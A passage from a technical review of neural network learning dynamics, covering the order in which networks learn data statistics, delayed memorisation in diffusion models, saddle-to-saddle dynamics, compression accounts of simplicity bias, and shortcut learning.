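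Rui Wang also shows that the $d^3$ limit does not apply to every denoising method. A two-stage learner, which starts from the curvature of a smoothed loss, can find a direction visible only in the fourth cumulant with about $d^2 \log d$ clean examples. In experiments with 64 to 192 dimensions, a network with eight hidden units needed a training set that grew roughly as $d^2$. This count excludes a fixed set of 65,536 examples used for validation and calibration. The network saw each clean example repeatedly with fresh noise, as ordinary diffusion models do, unlike in online learning. For greyscale CIFAR-10, $d^2$ is still about 20 times the number of training images, so reusing them does not close the gap by itself.

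### When SGD shrinks the weights to zero

The single neuron can fail if $w$ is not rescaled after every step. Early in training, $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$, and the inputs along $w$ are nearly Gaussian. Their score needs no correction, so whatever the neuron adds is an error. The middle term of the loss measures this error, and SGD can reduce it by making $w$ shorter. The pull towards $v$ is proportional to $\alpha^3$, which is much too weak to counteract this. Bardone, Merger and Goldt proved that without rescaling, both the length of $w$ and its overlap with $v$ shrink towards zero for certain activation functions.

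This happens even with the ideal activation function $\varphi = -c$, for which $w = v$ gives the lowest possible loss. The correction is harmful while it points in the wrong direction, and training switches it off before it reaches the right one. A strong signal in the mean or covariance can prevent this, because it pulls the weights much harder at the start.

In simulations with 100 inputs, a denoiser with one hidden unit stayed near zero, but one with 100 units found $v$ using either ReLU or its square as the activation function. The wide network succeeded with both Adam and SGD, so the choice of optimiser does not explain its success. Bardone, Merger and Goldt suggest that the units may repel one another and so resist the pull towards zero, but they leave this for future work.

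Deeper networks found $v$ with tanh or sigmoid activations but not with squared ReLU, probably because repeated squaring made their values explode. Bardone, Merger and Goldt report that replacing $-\tanh(s)$ by $-\tanh(10s)/10$ removes the shrinkage, and they suggest that early layers might have a similar effect. The loss formula does not support this explanation, because if $w \cdot x$ is Gaussian, the middle term grows with the length of $w$ for every odd activation function that only rises or only falls, including the rescaled one.

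### When good images appear and when memorisation begins

A diffusion model trained for long enough on a fixed set of images can start to reproduce them. The denoiser with the lowest training loss is

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

where the sums run over the training images $x_i$. At low noise it returns almost exactly the nearest training image, so generation ends at an image the model has already seen. In practice, models trained on enough images produce new ones.

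Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training time explains much of why these models don't reproduce their training images. They trained U-nets on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality. They counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

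Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images $n$. Memorisation began later, at about $300n$ steps, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. With 32,768 images, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps. The period in which a model generates good new images therefore grows with the training set. By this rule, a model trained on 330 images or fewer would start to memorise before it reached good quality.

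Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorisation started after a number of steps proportional to the training set size $n$, even when they used all the images at every step. Each model had then seen every image equally often after a given number of steps, so the delay with larger training sets can't be explained only by the network seeing each image less often.

Doubling the network's width halved both the time to good images and the time to memorisation, so the ratio between them stayed the same. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the number of parameters only between 1 and 16 million. They also expect each network to have a training-set size above which it cannot represent the memorising solution, however long it trains.

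They explain the delay with a solvable model that has fixed random weights in its first layer and trains only the second. When the model has many more hidden units than the number of training examples, $n$, the rates at which it learns fall into two well-separated groups. The fast group produces an approximation to the true score and does not depend on $n$. The slow group fits the irregularities of the particular training set, in a time proportional to $n$. At low noise, the ideal denoiser for a finite training set changes abruptly between neighbouring images, and networks are slow to learn these changes.

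The data in this solvable model are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so delayed memorisation does not depend on a late stage in which the network learns higher cumulants. How the two processes interact in photographs is unknown. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), which also relies on Gaussian approximations, leaves the effect of learning non-Gaussian statistics on memorisation to further work. The available step counts cannot settle the question because they come from different optimisers. The Gaussian stage lasted 1,000 steps with Adam, while good images took 100,000 steps with SGD with momentum, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that Adam needs far fewer steps.

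## Whether staged learning explains generalisation

A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, some of which give poor results on new examples. Classical learning theory gives an upper bound on the test error, calculated from the training error, the number of examples and the flexibility of the network. For large networks this bound is too loose to be useful. Batterman and Woodward attribute this to the theory's assumption that the data could have any distribution.

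Refinetti and colleagues start from the idea that a bias towards simple functions could prevent overfitting. Applied to statistics of the data, this idea becomes an argument with three premises:

- Networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones.
- Low-order statistics take fewer examples to estimate.
- Training can stop before the network fits detail that its examples are too few to support.

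The experiments on images, text and diffusion models support the first premise, at least for pairwise versus higher-order statistics. The other two premises have weaker support.

### How many examples higher orders need

CIFAR-10 images have 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances and about 3.7 trillion distinct fourth-order cumulants. The 50,000 training images contain about 154 million values in total, which is 33 for every variance or covariance but only one for every 24,000 fourth-order cumulants.

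This comparison assumes that a network has to estimate every cumulant separately. But a neuron with weights $w$ responds only to the distribution of $w \cdot x$, whose fourth cumulant is a single number. Suppose that $w \cdot x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is close to Gaussian. The average of the Hermite polynomial $h_k(w \cdot x)$ over $n$ examples then has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k!}{n}}.$$

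With 50,000 examples of a Gaussian variable with unit variance, the standard error of an estimated cumulant is about 0.006 at order two and 0.022 at order four. Matching the order-two precision at order four takes 12 times as many examples, while the number of cumulants for inputs with 3,072 dimensions rises by a factor of almost 800,000.

The count therefore doesn't apply to a network that needs only a few directions. Real networks may be like this. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that networks depend on a low-dimensional projection of their inputs when trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, or on photographs of land birds and water birds.

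The network still has to find the right directions. In the solvable models, this search makes higher-order correlations hard to learn, although correlated latent variables can shorten it considerably. The second premise is therefore true in a weaker form than one would infer from the count, because the main difficulty is finding a higher-order signal rather than measuring it.

### The perceptron with a limited number of examples

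Refinetti and colleagues also tested whether increasing the amount of data produces the same order of learning as increasing the training time. They trained their perceptron on fixed sets of $n$ examples from either the rectangular dataset or one of its two Gaussian clones. They then tested each trained perceptron on the rectangles and recorded its accuracy with early stopping.

For small $n$, training on the rectangles gave the same test error as training on Gaussians with the correct means and covariances. The two errors began to differ at larger $n$, and at roughly the same point, the exponent of the power law relating test accuracy to $n$ changed. Refinetti and colleagues left the theory of this change for later work.

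The result supports the second premise for this model. Below a certain number of examples, the higher cumulants of the rectangles did not affect how well the perceptron could perform. But the experiment used early stopping by design, so it does not show that ordinary training stops in time.

### Why an order of learning does not limit the error

A single-layer linear network shows when early stopping helps. Such a network learns a direction of variance $v$ at the rate $v/\tau$. Let the correct weight along this direction be $b$, and let the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After full training on $n$ examples, the weight equals $b$ plus a random error of variance $\sigma^2/(nv)$. If training stops at time $t$, the weight has covered a fraction $f = 1 - e^{-vt/\tau}$ of the distance from zero, and the direction adds

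$$(1-f)^2\, v b^2 + f^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

to the average squared test error. Ignoring the direction costs $vb^2$, and learning it fully costs $\sigma^2/n$. Stopping before the network learns a slow direction therefore helps only if $vb^2$ is the smaller of the two.

For example, take two directions with variances 1 and 0.01, and let $\sigma^2/n = 0.02$. At $t = 5\tau$ the network has learned 99% of the first weight and 5% of the second.

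| Correct weights | Test error when training stops at $5\tau$ | Test error after full training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.92 | 0.040 |

The network learns the directions in the same order in both cases. Stopping early helps with the first target but ruins performance on the second, which depends entirely on the slow direction. We therefore can't bound the test error from the order of learning without also assuming where the useful information lies.

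It is often suggested that SGD prefers smooth functions. Batterman and Woodward similarly argue that this preference explains generalisation only if smooth functions suit the data. In their view, it works for photographs because brightness changes slowly within objects and abruptly at their edges. They expect that learning may fail on data without such structure.

They also argue that classifying images accurately requires correlations among more than two pixels. The experiments with clones are consistent with this. A network that stopped training after its Gaussian stage would avoid fitting unreliable higher-order detail, but would classify images poorly.

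Image classifiers usually train well past the Gaussian stage, which took up less than 0.1% of training in ResNet18. Whatever keeps such a network from overfitting must therefore work during the remaining steps, when the network already uses higher-order statistics. There is stronger evidence that early stopping explains generalisation in diffusion models, which start to memorise later when the training set is larger.

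### What happens without the stages

If learning in stages causes good generalisation, removing the stages should make generalisation worse. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tests this with Muon, an optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4. Gradient descent updates each weight matrix by a sum of modes of the form $\sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$, where $s_\alpha$ is the strength of mode $\alpha$. Muon sets every strength to approximately 1, so weak modes grow as fast as strong ones.

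In a two-layer linear network, both layers' weights for a mode then grow at a constant rate, so their product grows as $t^2$ and the network learns a mode of strength $s$ in time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two modes have strengths 4 and 1, the weak mode takes half as long as the strong one, whereas gradient descent learns the strong mode first.

Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD with a simplified Muon on a task with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to produce the same four output vectors on every channel. All 49 source-channel pairs shared one hidden layer, and training covered 14 of them. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD-trained network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs. Its shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the minimum the task requires,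 while the rank after simplified Muon was much higher.

This is fairly direct evidence that learning modes one at a time can help a network find a rule that generalises. But we can conclude little from it about higher-order cumulants, because a linear network trained on squared error uses only pairwise statistics.

Less staged learning can also accompany better generalisation. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. In transformers, this method learns the directions of the data covariance more evenly than gradient descent does. According to the paper, this weaker simplicity bias is a key reason the method generalises better. Optimisers differ in more than the order in which they learn, so neither comparison isolates the effect of staging.

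### Frequent patterns first

Several theories could explain why networks learn simple things first, and it is not always clear which one applies. Biderman and colleagues give the example of OpenFold, a network that predicts protein structures. It seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions are close to the best lower-dimensional projections of its final ones. Biderman and colleagues ask whether any existing theory could have predicted this.

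Their own suggestion, that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, could also explain spectral bias if frequent patterns tend to involve slowly varying functions. Frequency does affect when language models learn facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Zucchet and others in which models learn facts after a long plateau, whose length depends on how often different entities occur.

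The frequency account predicts no preference between a low-order and a higher-order pattern that hold equally often. An experiment by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, comes close to testing this, although its purpose was to study the order of training examples. Each stimulus has three features with values $\pm 1$. The label $y$ equals the first feature, except that it flips for one combination of the other two. If that combination is $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, then

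$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_1x_2x_3\right).$$

All eight stimuli are equally common in the version without a curriculum. The rules $y = x_1$, $y = -x_1x_2$ and $y = -x_1x_2x_3$ are each right for 75% of them. The classes therefore differ by the same amount in a mean, two covariances and a third-order cumulant.

The networks, which had 32 hidden units and small initial weights, learned the single feature first. Accuracy on the six stimuli that follow the rule passed 60% after a median of 48 trials, compared with 144 for the two exceptions. In all 63 networks, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance during the first half of training, as it would in a network following the rule $y = x_1$.

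As in Bardone and Goldt's synthetic task, frequency cannot explain this preference. But $x_1$ is also a simpler function than a product of features, so Rubruck and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the preference depends on the order of the statistic or the complexity of the function. An equivalent test for text would compare two-word and three-word phrases that are equally common.

### From one saddle point to the next

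*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains the stages of learning by the number of units a network effectively uses. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged, and for many activation functions the gradient stays zero too. The larger network therefore has a stationary point at the same solution. This is usually a saddle point, where the loss can still fall in some directions. Two units with identical weights also act as one, because they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Training can pass close to a series of such points, with a plateau at each, and the network gains one or a few effective units each time it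 leaves a plateau.

In a two-layer linear network, the strengths of the modes determine the order. If the weights start at size $\epsilon$, then by the time the strongest mode has grown to a size of about 1, a weaker mode has reached only

$$\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two strengths. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.03 when the weaker mode has a quarter of the strength. When it has nine tenths of the strength, the value is 0.63 and the two stages merge. In networks whose output is quadratic in the first-layer weights, such as simplified attention models, the starting weights matter more. Each unit grows faster as it gets larger, so one that starts with larger weights can escape well before the others.

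Less is proven for deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how gradient descent leaves the first saddle point, where all the weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other, so at least twice any other in the sixteenth layer.

Learning cumulants in order is distinct from gaining effective units, though both may occur in the same network. The perceptron trained on the rectangular dataset has only one unit, yet it learns means first, then covariances, then higher cumulants. Deep linear networks gain effective units one at a time but never use more than pairwise statistics.

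For larger networks, the accounts make different predictions about the effect of large initial weights. Such weights can remove the plateaus between saddle points, but an order set by cumulants should remain. The pre-trained ResNet18 kept the usual order despite its large initial weights. This favours the cumulant account, but not decisively, because the network's last layer was probably new rather than pre-trained.

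### Description length against fit

According to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the information needed to recover the labels with its help. For $N$ examples, the total length is

$$L + Nc,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits that describe the rule and $c$ is the average number of further bits per label. A simple rule has a small $L$ and an accurate rule has a small $c$. A more complex but more accurate rule gives the shorter description once

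$$N > \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

If the simple rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per label, and the complex rule takes 2,100 bits plus 0.1 bits per label, the switch to the complex rule comes at 5,000 examples, above which it takes fewer bits in total.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which the network has to tell whether a digit is less than or greater than five. The digit's shape determines the label, but its colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image can also help predict it. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test images. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

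The agreement is impressive, but the theory does not explain why the network learns some features faster than others. To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data where only one feature was informative and added up its excess loss until it converged. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The theory can thus predict which feature the network will rely on from how quickly it learns each one separately. The order of the relevant cumulants could partly explain the differences in speed.

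The two accounts would make different predictions about a mean difference spread over thousands of pixels in an arbitrary pattern. Describing it takes thousands of numbers, whereas describing a difference in the correlation between two particular pixels takes only a few. With few examples, a network that favours the shortest description could use the correlation first, while one that learns lower-order cumulants first would start with the mean difference. Marty and colleagues varied how predictive and how complex their features were, but did not compare cumulants of different orders.

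### When could a higher-order signal come first?

Networks can learn a higher-order signal first if there is no simpler one. Rubruck and colleagues also trained networks on a task where the label depends on whether two features agree. Neither feature is informative by itself, so the classes have the same means and differ only in a covariance. Accuracy rose from 53% in the first block of training to 92% in the last. With a rule based on a single feature, it rose from 64% to 95%.

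Such a task can become very hard with more features. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) discusses parity, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen inputs equal $-1$. The rule is short, since specifying 10 relevant inputs out of 100 takes only about 44 bits. But SGD has no lower-order term to learn first, as with the single product $x_1x_2x_3$ in the staircase theory. The paper also cites 2026 work on transformers whose simplicity bias is so extreme that they fail to learn some constructed datasets with noise.

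In the theory of a single neuron, the usual order can reverse in two ways even when a lower-order signal is present. The first is if the mean difference is extremely weak. From a random start, the pull of a fourth cumulant is about $d^{-3/2}$ for $d$ inputs, so the mean difference would have to be smaller than that, ignoring constants, or below about 0.0007 for 128 inputs. Detecting such a small difference takes about $d^3$ examples even when its direction is known, as many as plain online SGD needs to find the fourth cumulant. The second is if the initial weights already overlap with the higher-order direction, perhaps because of earlier training.

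None of the experiments described so far demonstrates either case. The closest result is that the simplified Muon finishes learning weak modes before strong ones, but both kinds of mode are pairwise statistics. The prediction that networks trained on hierarchical data learn some nearby third-order relations before distant pairwise ones is also untested.

### Shortcuts

A network with low test error may still rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. A common example is a bird classifier that uses the background to tell water birds from land birds.

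Learning simple features first can make such a preference permanent. With the usual losses, the gradient for an example shrinks as the network's error on it shrinks, so once a simple feature predicts every label, little error remains to drive the learning of other features.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images made of two halves. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify every image. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and randomising the photographs did not affect their performance. The digits 0 and 1 have very different mean images, so the distributional simplicity bias would also predict that the networks use the digit.

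The preference may be less absolute than it seemed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same task and treats the directions with the largest singular values as the network's most important features. It reports that networks do generally respond to the photographs.

Longer training may not reduce simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero, and suggests that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to new tasks.

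Rubruck and colleagues studied why it is hard for a network to recover a feature that it has learned to ignore. The hidden units barely respond to the ignored feature, so its gradients are weak. The researchers first trained some networks on a single-feature rule and others on the rule where two features have to agree. Afterwards, the first group's hidden layers represented the eight stimuli along essentially one dimension, and the second group's along about three. Both groups then learned the task with exceptions.

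Gradually introducing the exceptions improved accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points in the first group and 1.8 in the second. When the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights, the two groups benefited equally. The difference therefore came from the compressed hidden layer.

Training on more data can reduce or increase a network's reliance on shortcuts. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, when networks could use either colour or digit shape, those trained on few examples used colour and those trained on more used shape. When the choice was between shape and a watermark, networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more examples. The watermarks predicted the labels better than the shapes did, but learning them meant memorising many patterns that would not be valid in a new setting.

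The best optimiser also depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each MNIST digit a pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and performed better on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon performed better because SGD learned the pixel first.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found a similar dependence on the task in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured simplicity bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, and varied it by smoothing the activation functions of some models and rescaling the normalisation layers of others. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on images from a different distribution and more resistant to images designed to fool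 another model, while those with a weaker bias were more resistant to images designed to fool the model itself. The best degree of this kind of simplicity bias therefore varied by task, but the study did not test the order in which networks learn cumulants.
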